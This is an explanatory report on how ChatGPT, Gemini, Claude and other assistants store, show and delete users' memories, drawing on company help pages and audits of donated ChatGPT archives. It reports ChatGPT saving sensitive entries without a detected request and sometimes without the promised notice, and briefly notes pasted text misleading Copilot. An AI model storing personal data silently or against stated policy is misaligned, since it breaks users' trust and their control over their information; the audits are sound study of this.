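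OpenAI's statements to users about sensitive information have also varied. In 2024 it promised to steer ChatGPT away from remembering things like health details unless the user asked, and it repeated this in its Q&A about the yearly recap. On its current help page, OpenAI says that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it, and advises them to review their settings and sources. The two statements are compatible, since a system trained to avoid something can still do it, but the newer advice relies on users to check for sensitive information themselves.

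The sources under an answer can include a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or a connected email. The user can open a source, mark it as relevant or not, and in some cases correct or delete it there. When OpenAI extended the feature to past chats in January 2026, it wrote that any past chat used to answer a question would appear. But OpenAI now warns on its help page that sources may not show every factor that shaped a response.

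The summary and the sources are both incomplete, and one doesn't necessarily show what the other leaves out. A detail missing from the summary may appear as a source when ChatGPT uses it. If it appears in neither, the user can still ask ChatGPT, as OpenAI suggests for anyone who wants more detail than the summary gives. That answer may also be incomplete, because it comes from the same model that decides which context is relevant. It is also easy to miss that ChatGPT can put remembered details, such as the user's location or diet, into web search queries.

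"Don't mention this again" seems to require ChatGPT to keep some of the information rather than delete it, because it needs a record of who Stan is to avoid bringing him up.

### Turning memory off, in whole or in part

The summary page has an option called "Delete and turn off memory". OpenAI says this deletes the remembered information shown in the summary, turns memory off and leaves past chats unchanged. The summary can omit things that ChatGPT remembers, and OpenAI's description doesn't make clear what happens to those.

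Accounts that still have separate settings for saved memories and chat history work differently. If a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off the use of chat history but doesn't delete the saved entries. A user who expects both settings to work the same way could easily think she has deleted her saved memories when she has only stopped ChatGPT from using them.

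Neither arrangement stops every use of past context. Even with memory off, OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of it for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Ads have a separate control. When OpenAI began testing ads on its free and cheapest plans in February 2026, it said the ads could draw on past chats and memories if the user had ad personalization on.

In 2024, temporary chat neither used memory nor added to it. Since August 2026, users have been able to start a temporary chat that uses their memories but creates no new ones. According to that month's release notes, temporary chats don't use memories by default, but according to the October help page, users who don't want memories used should select "Unpersonalized". Users may want to check the setting before typing, because they can't change it once the conversation starts.

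OpenAI introduced locked chats in October 2026, mainly to hide conversations from the regular history. A user can lock an ordinary chat partway through, and new messages in it then don't personalize other chats. Locking doesn't remove what ChatGPT had already remembered, though, and if the user later unlocks the chat permanently, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation for memory.

A user can use projects to separate parts of her life, such as her health and her job applications. With "project-only memory", ChatGPT can use conversations from the same project but nothing from outside it, and what she says there stays out of her other chats. Of all ChatGPT's controls, this comes closest to Nissenbaum's idea that information should stay in the setting where someone shared it. But the user has to set this up herself, and ChatGPT won't move a question about side effects into the health project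 for her.

OpenAI leaves improved memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and certain regulated workspaces, and warns against entering patient information when using the feature. It asks administrators to tell affected members about this restriction before turning the feature on.

### Going back to the list

Where the option is available, a user can return to the older system by selecting "Saved memories" in the memory settings. Her chat history stays as it is, and she can switch back later.

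Some users want the list for reasons that have little to do with privacy. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, Deltarune argued that an automatic summary can't preserve exceptions and priorities as reliably as entries the user manages. Another post compared saved memories to a database and the summary to a dashboard, and raised the concern that detailed notes about medication would shrink to a line about insomnia and sleeping pills. A reply signed "Mark G." said the summary was not intended to replace saved memories. Yet OpenAI's help page presents the two systems as alternatives and calls the list "legacy", a word software companies often use for things they plan to retire.

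The legacy list with "Reference chat history" turned off is probably the best available option for a user who cares most about knowing what ChatGPT stores, if her account offers both settings. ChatGPT would then keep memories as separate entries that she can read in full and that don't change in the background. She would lose the gains OpenAI measured, and ChatGPT would again treat her as being in Singapore until she corrected it.

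### What it takes to remove one fact

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT in March about the side effects of sertraline, an antidepressant, and added, "Remember that I take it." ChatGPT saved the entry "User takes sertraline". By autumn, ChatGPT's summary of her includes the line "Manages anxiety with medication and running." She now wants ChatGPT to have no record of the drug, but each action available to her would only partly achieve this.

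| Action | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the saved memory | The separate entry | The March chat and the line in the summary |
| Delete the March chat | That conversation | The saved memory, the summary and other chats that mention the drug |
| Delete the line in the summary | The line | The saved memory and the chats |
| Select "Don't mention this again" | None of the sources | The chats, the saved memory and any files or emails |
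| Select "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | All past chats |

OpenAI's instructions amount to doing the first three and then checking everywhere else the drug might appear. She should look through her archived chats and the files in her Library, where she may have uploaded a prescription. If she has connected Gmail, a message from her pharmacy is another source. Disconnecting Gmail stops ChatGPT from reading it in future, but any chat that already used the message still contains information from it, so she has to delete that chat too. If she mentioned the drug in her custom instructions, she must edit those as well.

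OpenAI doesn't prescribe an order, but it makes sense to delete the sources before the line in the summary. The background process builds the profile from her chats, so a later revision could mention the medication again if the March conversation still exists.

She should also delete the line rather than correct it. If she types "I no longer take sertraline," ChatGPT may handle it as it handled Singapore and record that she *used to* take the drug. Asking ChatGPT to forget the drug in a regular chat has a similar drawback, because the request itself mentions the drug. She can avoid this by using the settings pages or deleting the chat afterwards.

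Then she has to wait for the deletions to take effect, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. OpenAI also lets some users restore earlier versions of the saved list, but its deletion instructions don't mention these versions, so it is unclear what happens to them.

To check the result, she could open a temporary chat with personalization on and ask what medication she takes. OpenAI says such a chat can use her existing memories without adding to them, so the question won't create a new memory about the medication. If ChatGPT mentions sertraline, she has missed something. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the information is gone, because ChatGPT doesn't look up everything it has stored for every question, and Jarin and colleagues recovered some supposedly deleted facts from every assistant they tested.

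## Gemini, Claude and other assistants

OpenAI replaced a list of memories with a profile that changes in the background. Anthropic did the opposite with Claude, replacing a summary rewritten every day with a list of short files. Google let Gemini learn from users' past chats for more than a year before giving them a page where they could read what Gemini had learned.

### Gemini: saved info, then past chats

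Gemini's memory began in November 2024 with saved info, the facts and instructions that users typed on a settings page or asked Gemini to remember. According to Nerds Chalk's *How to Use Google Gemini Memory*, the first version was available only on the web to Gemini Advanced subscribers. Users could add, edit and delete entries, which never expired. The user usually started each write, but the guide lists "I prefer" among the phrases that Gemini recognized, so someone who mentioned preferring short recipes might have created an entry unintentionally.

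In *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, Citron (2025) announced on February 13, 2025, that Gemini could also recall subscribers' old conversations. The feature gave users no new list to manage. To stop Gemini from recalling something they had said, users had to delete the chat, shorten the time Google kept their history, or turn the history off.

Subscribers previously had to ask Gemini to consult their past chats, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025). From August 13, 2025, Gemini could do so without being asked. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* gives the example of a user who once discussed a favorite comic book and later asks for a birthday party theme "unique to me." Gemini suggests a party based on one of the book's characters, though the request doesn't mention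 the book or tell Gemini to look for it.

Google turned this setting on by default. It started in selected countries with only Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google later extended it to all users in Canada. In February 2026 it reached free users everywhere except Europe, according to Li's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users*. The UK followed around April, again on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* describes the same default across Europe. Google's privacy terms also changed, and ConductAtlas, which compares versions of such terms, preserves an older sentence that limited the feature to places outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

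Google has renamed these features so often that older instructions are hard to follow. In March 2026, Sanglaji (2026) announced in *Make the switch* that "past chats" would become "memory". Saved info is now "Instructions for Gemini" in many regions, and the settings have moved from "Personal context" to "Personal Intelligence". A user who follows a 2025 guide to switch off "Your past chats with Gemini" may look for a label that Google has dropped. Google's help center has separate articles on memory, managing what Gemini remembers, connected apps and the memory summary, so users have to read several to learn everything Gemini can draw on.

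Sanglaji also introduced a way to import memories from another assistant. The user copies a prompt from Gemini into an assistant such as ChatGPT, which summarizes the information it has about her, and she pastes the summary into Gemini. Unusually, she can read the whole text of a memory write before it happens and remove anything she doesn't want saved, such as a line about her health. But the summary may also include ChatGPT's guesses about her, and Gemini has no obvious way to distinguish those from things she said. Users can instead upload their entire chat history as a ZIP file, which few people will read through first.

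### Connected Google apps are a separate choice

In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. These connections are off by default, and users choose which apps to link (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). Users who have never changed their Gemini settings will therefore usually have memory of past chats on and connected apps off.

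Woodward's own example shows why the separate choice matters. He needed his license plate number while in line at a tire shop, and Gemini found it in one of his photos. It also suggested all-weather tires after finding pictures of family road trips to Oklahoma. He hadn't told Gemini his plate number or mentioned the trips. Users can't check a conclusion drawn from thousands of photos by recalling what they told the assistant. Woodward warns that hundreds of pictures of a user at a golf course could lead Gemini to assume he loves golf, when he was only there for his son.

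At launch, only paying subscribers in the US could connect their apps this way. By July 2026, Google's *Personal Intelligence* page described a beta for eligible users worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. So a Gemini user in London could have memory of her past chats on by default but be unable to link her Gmail for personalization.

Personal Intelligence also has a switch for individual chats, which Google was introducing gradually in the spring of 2026. With it off, Gemini doesn't use past chats, the user's instructions or connected apps to personalize its answers. Google still saves the conversation and can use it to personalize later ones, so a user who wants to keep a question about sertraline out of her history needs a temporary chat instead.

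### A page for what Gemini has inferred

Google calls what Gemini derives from old conversations "personalized insights". As of August 10, 2026, the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the questions and answers published with it described three ways for users to control this process: deleting chats, turning memory off, and managing the instructions they had given. Google did not describe a page that listed the insights themselves.

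Users could thus control what went into the profile but not see what Gemini inferred from it. Suppose a user had asked about sertraline, sleep and running in three separate chats, and Gemini had inferred that she was managing anxiety. She could find the three chats in her history, but none would contain that inference. She could ask Gemini what it knew about her, and it might tell her.

On June 29, Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (2026) reported an unreleased option in Gemini's settings that would prompt it to tell users what it knew and let them correct it. By October 26, Google had added a "memory summary" to its privacy pages, where users can "view, edit and delete" what Gemini understands about them. They can also add details, and can open the summary by asking Gemini, "What do you know about me?"

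Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported on November 10 that Google officially supported the summary only for adults in the US with a paid Google AI plan. However, Android Authority found it working on a free account outside the US, in desktop and mobile browsers but not in the Gemini mobile app. Under the official limits, many people whose chats Gemini learns from by default, such as free users in the UK, have no guaranteed way to read what it has learned.

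Reporters disagree about how complete Gemini's memory summary is. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, wrote that it lets users check "exactly" what Gemini knows, while Davies (2026), in *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*, called it a snapshot. Google doesn't promise on its privacy pages that the summary contains everything, which better fits Davies's description.

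Google's wording leaves two other points unclear. The first is whether deleting a line from the summary is enough when the chat behind it still exists. Google invites users to delete information they no longer want saved, but it also tells them to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop using information from it, so it is safer to delete both. The second is what happens when a user turns the summary off. Memory has a separate switch, so turning off the summary may remove the page while Gemini keeps learning from the user's chats. A user who wants to stop the learning should turn off memory itself.

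Neither the launch posts nor the privacy pages mention a write notice for any of this. Going by those documents, Gemini updates its memory silently, and eligible users can view the result afterwards.

### Finding out what shaped a Gemini answer

Google qualifies each of Gemini's source labels differently. Users will "usually" see "Your saved info" when Gemini relies on an entry they saved. According to Citron, Gemini "may indicate" that it used past chats. With connected apps, according to Woodward, it "will try" to mention or explain what it used. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that Gemini did not use memory.

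Users can also ask a follow-up question such as "Did you use any info from past chats", which Li suggests. Woodward likewise advises asking Gemini when it gives no explanation. As with ChatGPT, the reply may be wrong or incomplete.

A better check is the "Try without personalization" button, which Google says regenerates a personalized response without the personal information. If the comic-book party turns into a party with balloons and a treasure hunt, memory probably shaped the first answer. This comparison tests the effect directly, without relying on Gemini to report it, but it isn't conclusive because a model can give two different answers to the same question anyway. It also doesn't show which chat or entry made the difference.

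### Removing one fact from Gemini

Suppose the user who takes sertraline uses Gemini instead of ChatGPT. If she asked Gemini to remember the drug, the entry stays among her instructions until she deletes it. If she only mentioned it in conversation, she can delete that chat, which according to Google stops Gemini from using it to personalize her answers. In ChatGPT, deleting the chat may not be enough, because ChatGPT's summary can remain afterward.

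If her pharmacy's emails are in Gmail and she has linked Gmail to Gemini, Google tells her to delete every chat that contains the information and also disconnect Gmail. If she does only one of these, Gemini might still find the drug in an old chat or in her email. She could delete the pharmacy's emails instead of disconnecting Gmail, but Google warns that Gemini may take days to reflect this.

Gemini also deletes chat history after 18 months by default, and the user can change this to three months, 36 months or never. A shorter period should limit how far back Gemini's memory reaches. Entries the user asked Gemini to save don't expire with the chats.

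None of this removes every copy of a chat. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes her history, though Google disconnects it from her account before sending it to outside reviewers. Those copies matter for privacy, but they shouldn't lead Gemini to mention sertraline in a later chat.

### Claude's daily summary

Claude's memory first reached Team and Enterprise customers in September 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* describes it as focusing on projects, clients and working habits. Users turned it on in the settings, and Claude then wrote a single summary from each user's past chats. Users could read their summary in the settings and change it by telling Claude what to focus on or ignore.

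Max subscribers got memory in Claude on October 23, 2025, and Pro subscribers got it over the following two weeks. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that free users got it on March 2, 2026. Memory is now on by default for all three groups.

Claude refreshed its memory summary every 24 hours, so a deadline that a user mentioned in the morning might not appear there until the next day. The user's own corrections to the summary took effect in the next conversation. Because of the daily refresh, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the summary within a day, so the user didn't have to delete them there separately.

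### Topics saved during the chat

On July 10, 2026, Anthropic replaced the daily summary with separate entries, sorted by category, that Claude reads and updates during a conversation. Since August 25, users have been able to see these entries under "Topics" in the memory settings. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes each topic as a short file. If Claude has saved a company's old name, the user can correct it in one file and every later conversation will use the new name.

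Claude now writes to memory during the conversation, so it could announce every save immediately, but Anthropic has it do so only for sensitive topics. If a user mentions an everyday fact, such as a deadline moving to September, Claude should know it in the next chat. The user can easily inspect Claude's memory, but Anthropic doesn't promise to tell her when Claude saves such a fact.

Claude also remembers a wider range of information than before. According to Anthropic's help page, the older version of memory focuses on work: the user's role, projects, technical preferences and communication style. The current version adds "the people and places in your work and life". A user who got used to the work-focused version in 2025 might not expect Claude to remember her sister's name or the town where her parents live.

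Moving users to the new system could lose some of their memories. Anthropic let users export their old memory until September 9, 2026. It told anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something to paste the old memory back and highlight the missing part, which helped only those who noticed the gap in time.

Anthropic promises that the Topics page shows everything Claude remembers, which is a stronger promise than OpenAI makes about ChatGPT's summary. Jarin and colleagues found that assistants on average stored more than they showed, but they ran their tests in June and July 2026, before the Topics page took its current form. Their result is a reason to check Anthropic's promise again, but it doesn't refute it.

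Since August, Claude has also used the same memory in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks such as preparing reports and budgets. A user's remarks in chat about a difficult colleague could therefore be available when she later asks Cowork for a project update. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) notes that users can't turn memory off in Cowork and keep it on in chat. However, Cowork sessions that run on the user's own computer don't use memory, and each project has its own memory, so a user can keep parts of her life separate by setting up projects for them.

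### Notices for sensitive topics only

Claude treats a remembered fact in one of three ways, depending on what it is about.

Ordinary information, such as a job title or a preference for short emails, goes into memory without a promised notice.

Claude doesn't save information about health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects to memory unless the user turns on "Include sensitive topics in memory". The first time it declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice in the chat, from which the user can turn the setting on. Once the setting is on, Claude shows a notice above the message box each time it saves something sensitive. It doesn't save sensitive things the user said earlier.

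Claude never saves a few kinds of information to memory, even when the user asks. Anthropic lists government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status. Claude tells the user when it can't save something for this reason.

If the setting is off and a user mentions a gluten allergy while planning her meals, Claude can take the allergy into account in that chat but won't store it. If the setting is on, Claude saves the allergy, and she sees a notice that lets her review the entry or change her settings.

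Older versions of Claude's iOS and Android apps can't display the notice, so on those versions Claude doesn't save the sensitive item at all. Neither OpenAI nor Google describes a rule that lets the assistant store something only if it can show the user a notice. The rule can't guarantee that the user reads the notice, but it does prevent an outdated app from saving a sensitive item without showing one.

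Claude announces only sensitive topics, which should cause less habituation than announcing everything. The scheme's main weakness is that Claude has to recognize that a fact is sensitive. Suppose a user writes, "No lunch meetings this month, I'm fasting for Ramadan." This is a scheduling preference, but it also reveals her religion. If Claude saves only "Avoids lunch meetings this month", it keeps the useful part and leaves out her religion. If it files the whole remark under her work schedule, it stores her religion without a notice, possibly with the setting for sensitive topics off. Anthropic says that it evaluates its memory safeguards, but neither its announcement nor its help page gives an error rate. The user can catch this kind of mistake only by reading her topics.

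Leaving sensitive topics out of memory also has a drawback. Claude shows a notice only the first time it declines to save one, so a user who closed that notice months ago may believe that Claude has saved her gluten allergy. If she then asks for dinner ideas in a new chat without mentioning the allergy, Claude could suggest wheat pasta. It is safer to check that an assistant has saved a medical restriction before relying on it to remember.

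Anthropic's wording is unclear about what declining a notice deletes. If the user declines a notice or later turns the setting off, Claude removes "any sensitive items already saved to memory". Taken literally, this means that declining to store a gluten allergy would also delete an older entry about depression that the user wanted to keep. Anthropic may mean only the item in the notice. It would help users to know which before they choose.

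Google leaves it to users to keep sensitive information out of Gemini's memory. It warns that with memory on, Gemini may personalize its answers using sensitive information from a user's chats, and recommends a temporary chat for anything she doesn't want remembered. For connected apps, Woodward writes that Gemini tries not to make unprompted assumptions about matters such as health. A Gemini user who wants to keep her diagnosis out of memory has to think of it in advance, while a Claude user with the default settings doesn't have to do anything, provided Claude recognizes the diagnosis as sensitive.

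### Deleting, pausing and resetting Claude's memory

Deleting a Claude chat doesn't currently delete the memories made from it, so users have to delete both, as with ChatGPT's saved memories. Memories also remain when a chat expires. Chat search, which is available only on paid plans, has its own switch, so turning memory off doesn't stop Claude from searching a subscriber's old conversations.

Claude's memory is still the easiest of the three assistants' to clean up for the user who takes sertraline. By default, Claude shouldn't have stored that she takes the drug. If she had turned on sensitive topics, she could delete the entry and the chat, or turn the setting off again and have Claude remove every sensitive item at once, though that would also delete the record of her gluten allergy.

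Users who want to stop memory altogether can pause or reset it. Pausing keeps existing entries but stops Claude from using them or adding more. Resetting permanently deletes all memories, including those of individual projects. Anthropic says that when a user resumes after a pause, both memory and sensitive-topics memory "will be on". Presumably this applies only to people who had sensitive-topics memory on before the pause, but anyone who had it off may want to check the setting after resuming.

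Incognito chats stay out of memory, but TechRepublic reports that Anthropic still keeps them for 30 days by default, and organizations can keep them longer.

Work accounts have stricter defaults. On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner has to allow memory and sensitive topics separately, and sensitive topics stay out of an employee's memory until that employee also opts in. If an owner later turns memory off for the organization, Anthropic immediately deletes every employee's memories.

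It is less clear whether the employer can see those memories. Anthropic says on the same help page that owners can't view or edit a member's memories, but also that administrators can export all memory data. The first statement may refer only to the settings screen. An employee deciding whether to save information about her health in a work account's memory should assume that the export could include it. Anthropic also doesn't log members' changes to their memories, so an organization couldn't audit who changed an entry.

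The retention rules for Claude's memory are also unclear. Anthropic says that it retains memory according to an organization's chat retention policy, yet a memory stays when the chat it came from expires. If a company deletes chats after 90 days, facts from those chats might remain available to Claude for much longer. The older summary didn't have this problem, because expired chats dropped out of it.

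### Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Le Chat

Memory is off by default in Mistral's Le Chat and on by default in Microsoft's Copilot. When Microsoft introduced Copilot's memory in April 2025, users could choose which types of information it stored or opt out entirely. Choosing by type is useful only if the software can sort what it stores, and in tests by Jarin and colleagues, pasted text could mislead Copilot.

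Meta began offering memory in Meta AI to users in the US and Canada in January 2025. The assistant could save what users told it to remember in one-to-one chats and also pick up details by itself, such as that someone is vegan. Users could delete these memories. xAI added memory to Grok in April 2025, except in the EU and the UK, and promised that users could see the memories Grok had stored and choose which to remove. These were the terms at launch and may have changed since.

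### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude compared

The table shows how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe their memory features. "None described" means that the company's announcements and help or privacy pages mention no such feature, which is weaker evidence than testing the product. The last column covers the older Claude summary that some Enterprise customers still have.

| | ChatGPT, improved memory | Gemini | Claude, current | Claude, older summary |
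|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of description | Late October 2026 | October–November 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Default | On for most personal accounts; regional differences | Memory on; connected apps off | On for personal plans; off for Team and Enterprise; sensitive topics off | On for the organization; members manage their own setting |
| Write notice | None described for the profile | None described | Each time Claude saves a sensitive topic; none promised for other topics | None described |
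| Readable store | Summary that may omit details | List of instructions; memory summary for eligible users, completeness unclear | List of topics that Anthropic describes as complete | One summary that Anthropic describes as complete |
| Editing | Correct or delete passages, or tell ChatGPT | Add, correct or delete details | Edit or delete each topic, or tell Claude | Tell Claude what to change |
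| Source labels | Yes, but may not show every factor | Yes, but not reliable for saved info and not guaranteed for past chats or connected apps | Links to past chats that Claude refers to; none described for topics | Links to past chats that Claude refers to |
| Effect of deleting a chat | Summary and saved memories can keep the information | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize answers; saved instructions stay | Memories made from the chat stay | Claude removes the chat's contribution within 24 hours |

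## What users' exported data show about stored memories

Researchers have asked ChatGPT users for copies of their data to find out what the assistant actually stored, since company documents describe what an assistant is supposed to store. Users can download an archive of their conversations, which until recently also recorded each saved memory. Two audits of these archives, covering users in very different countries, found that users had asked for fewer than one in twenty of the memory writes.

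### Finding memory writes in a chat archive

Dash and colleagues worked with part of a larger collection, which Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. The researchers recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They obtained their data under the GDPR's right of access, uploaded it to the researchers' website, and received $5 for their conversations and smaller sums for a survey and other files. The collection ran from July 2025 to January 2026, and the oldest conversations dated from December 2022.

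The archive contains messages that users don't normally see. When ChatGPT saved a memory, the model sent the text to the "bio" tool, which returned "model set context updated". Dash and colleagues searched for that response, then retrieved the model's message before it, which contains the memory, and the user's message before that. They could then compare what the user said with what ChatGPT saved. For example, if a user wrote "I'm vegetarian now", the next message might contain the entry "User is vegetarian".

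The archives of 80 participants contained 2,050 memory entries. Only 65 participants had any, and some of the other 15 may have switched memory off. The entries came from 1,058 conversations with 22,971 user messages, so even in those conversations ChatGPT wrote to memory after only about one message in eleven.

This method captures memories when they are written, so it can't show what a user's memory contains today. If a user later deleted "User is vegetarian" in her settings, the write would presumably still appear in the old conversation. Deleting the conversation would remove the write from the archive, but the memory might survive. The archives therefore don't show how often people corrected their memories on the settings page.

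### How many writes users asked for

Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching the user message before each memory write for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". They found requests in 84 cases, or 4.1%, and only 25 participants had made one. The paper attributes the other 96% of entries to ChatGPT's own initiative.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from a different population. They used archives from paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through the task website Clickworker. After dropping people with ten or fewer messages, they had 1,057 users and 179,057 conversations. They found 7,051 memory updates from 766 users and classed 95.36% of them as automatic. Their search covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for typing errors.

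A keyword search can undercount or overcount the memories that users requested. It can miss "from now on, use British spelling", and it misses a request that the user made several messages earlier. Dash and colleagues list only English search terms, although 30 of their 65 users with memories wrote mostly in other languages. But "How should I store basil?" contains one of the terms, so a memory that ChatGPT saved after that question would count as requested.

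These mistakes would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If the search by Dash and colleagues found only one in four requests, users asked for about 16% of the entries, and ChatGPT still initiated the rest. For users to have asked for half, the search would have had to miss about eleven in twelve requests.

A third analysis shows how much the exact percentage depends on the method. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 users, apparently from the same donated archives that Zaman and Hoque used. GPT-5 detected signs that the user had asked for the memory in only 0.6% of them. Garimella describes the work as a first pass that took a few hours, and doesn't say whether GPT-5 was given the users' messages or only the saved text. With only the saved text, it would miss most requests, because "User is vegetarian" reads the same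 whether or not the user asked ChatGPT to remember it.

| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque | Garimella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with memories | 65 | 766 | 766 |
| What they counted | 2,050 entries | 7,051 updates, apparently grouped by conversation | 12,112 unique entries |
| How they looked for requests | Keywords | Keywords in four languages, allowing for typing errors | GPT-5 |
| Share with a detected request | 4.1% | 4.64% | 0.6% |

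### Unrequested writes could still come with a notice

Users may have seen notices of these writes, because ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice covered this kind of saved memory. In a January 2026 screenshot in the appendix to the paper by Dash and colleagues, a user has typed "I prefer work life balance" without asking ChatGPT to remember it. ChatGPT replies that it will keep this in mind, and the screen shows "Updated saved memory", the full text of the entry and a link for managing memories. The audit's method would put this write among the 96%, even though the user could see what ChatGPT had saved.

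However, Zaman and Hoque report that in their own tests, the "memory updated" notice didn't always appear when ChatGPT saved something. They don't say how many tests they ran or how often the notice was missing. Some memories may also have been saved in the feature's first months, before OpenAI announced the notice, but neither audit breaks down its results by date.

Zaman and Hoque acknowledge that their data can't test the notices. Neither set of archives shows whether a user read one, so it is unknown whether few or most of the updates were silent.

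### What the entries contained

Dash and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify each entry using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of entries and special-category data, such as health or religion, in 7%. Among participants, 91% had at least one entry with personal data, 54% had at least one with special-category data, and 35% had at least one about health. Participants with memories averaged about 32 entries each, so even a rare kind of entry appeared in many people's lists.

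The 28% is roughly the share of entries that mention a name, a job, a family or some other fact that identifies a person or describes their circumstances. It is not an estimate of the share that is legally personal data. The GDPR's definition includes any information relating to an identifiable person, which would cover "User prefers short answers" in an account under the user's email address. GPT-4o's instructions used a narrower definition and gave a language preference as an example of non-personal information.

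Two members of the team checked the labels on 100 English entries. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, but their average agreement with GPT-4o was 74%. This disagreement matters most for rare categories. If 7 entries in 100 contain special-category data, a few wrong labels could halve or double the figure, and the paper doesn't report whether GPT-4o tended to apply that label too often or too rarely. It seems safe to conclude that ChatGPT saved some health and other sensitive information for many participants, but the 7% figure is much less reliable.

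The labels for psychological content were more reliable, with 93% agreement between GPT-4o and the human annotators. GPT-4o found such content in 52% of entries, but the category is very broad. It comes from research on "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think, feel and want. Nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, so "User prefers work-life balance" would probably count. Some entries were more intimate. One recorded that the user had been lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another that the user feared failure when making career decisions.

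Garimella considered about 65% of the entries in the larger collection mundane (for example, a preference for concise replies). But one entry contained a database username and password from a student's homework, and one contained an access token for an analytics service. Another 5.8% identified people other than the user, such as children, spouses and coworkers. A write notice can't help these people, because only the user sees it.

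### How closely memories matched what users said

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users had said. The figure measures word overlap, not the share of entries that were accurate. On average, 84% of the words in an entry appeared somewhere in the user's messages or in earlier memories. This is weak evidence of grounding, because a long chat history contains most common words and earlier memories are in ChatGPT's own wording. When the researchers compared each entry with only the message that triggered it, the average overlap was 47%. Words can also match when the meaning is wrong. If a user wrote "my sister is vegetarian" and ChatGPT saved "User is vegetarian", most of the words would match.

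In their other, more informative test, GPT-4o read each entry alongside the user's history and judged whether the entry followed from it. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The researchers checked 50 of these ratings and mostly agreed with them.

About 9% of entries had little or no visible support, or roughly three per participant with memories. Some of these weren't errors. GPT-4o couldn't see uploaded files, so an entry looked unsupported if ChatGPT had taken the user's name from an uploaded document. In other cases ChatGPT inferred too much from a request, as when a user asked for bands like Nirvana and it saved "User likes Nirvana." That guess is harmless and probably right, but if ChatGPT treated a question about an illness the same way, it could record a diagnosis the user doesn't have.

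### Health details in memory

Zaman and Hoque had an open model, Llama 3.3, label both conversations and memories, and it flagged personal health information in 21% of conversations and 41% of memory updates. The labels are too loose to conclude from this gap that ChatGPT favored health details when saving memories. In 62% of the memories labeled as health information, the main disclosure was something like age, gender or occupation, which Llama was supposed to count only when it gave context to a medical question. Llama also rated 82% of all memory updates as posing no risk, a score its instructions reserved for text without personal health data, so the 82% and 41% figures can't both be right.

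A stricter count includes only symptoms, stigmatized conditions (such as mental illness, HIV or addiction) and direct clinical identifiers (such as a patient's record number). That leaves 328 updates, or 4.7%. Figures from Dash and colleagues imply a similar share, about 4% of entries, contains health information.

Zaman and Hoque argue that when ChatGPT condenses a conversation into a memory, it turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. One anonymized memory in their paper reads "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever" and also lists mild shortness of breath when walking. The user might have been ill for only a week in February. But the memory is in the present tense and has no date, so if she asks for a running plan in June, ChatGPT may still treat her as ill.

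The paper doesn't count how often this happened. It prints the memories without the conversations behind them, so readers can't check them against what users said or tell what ChatGPT left out. A language model also replaced identifying details in the examples with invented ones, which protects the users. The audit couldn't detect one likely mistake, recording someone else's symptom as the user's, because Llama was instructed to assume that a symptom was the user's own unless she said otherwise. If ChatGPT recorded her father's bad knee as hers, Llama would have had no basis for flagging it.

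Zaman and Hoque's data don't support their further claim that memory "disproportionately retains high-risk diagnostic traits". High-risk content made up 3.62% of conversations and 3.63% of memory updates. Symptoms accounted for 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory. ChatGPT's wording of these memories seems a better-founded concern than the number it kept.

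### Sensitive memories and OpenAI's policy

In 2024, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would avoid saving sensitive information unless the user asked, and that promise still applied when researchers collected these archives. OpenAI said in its memory FAQ, which Dash and colleagues captured on January 23, 2026, that it had trained ChatGPT to behave this way. Dash and colleagues also cite a leaked copy of ChatGPT's instructions, which told the model not to save information about race, religion or health without an explicit request.

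A sensitive memory doesn't breach this policy if the user asked for it. The paper doesn't report how many sensitive entries followed a request, but its totals allow a rough check. About 143 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were labeled sensitive, and the keyword search found only 84 requests. Even if all 84 concerned health, religion or a similar subject, about 60 sensitive entries would have had no detected request. Wrong labels and missed requests might explain some of these, but probably not all, so ChatGPT's practice fell short of what OpenAI had told users to expect.

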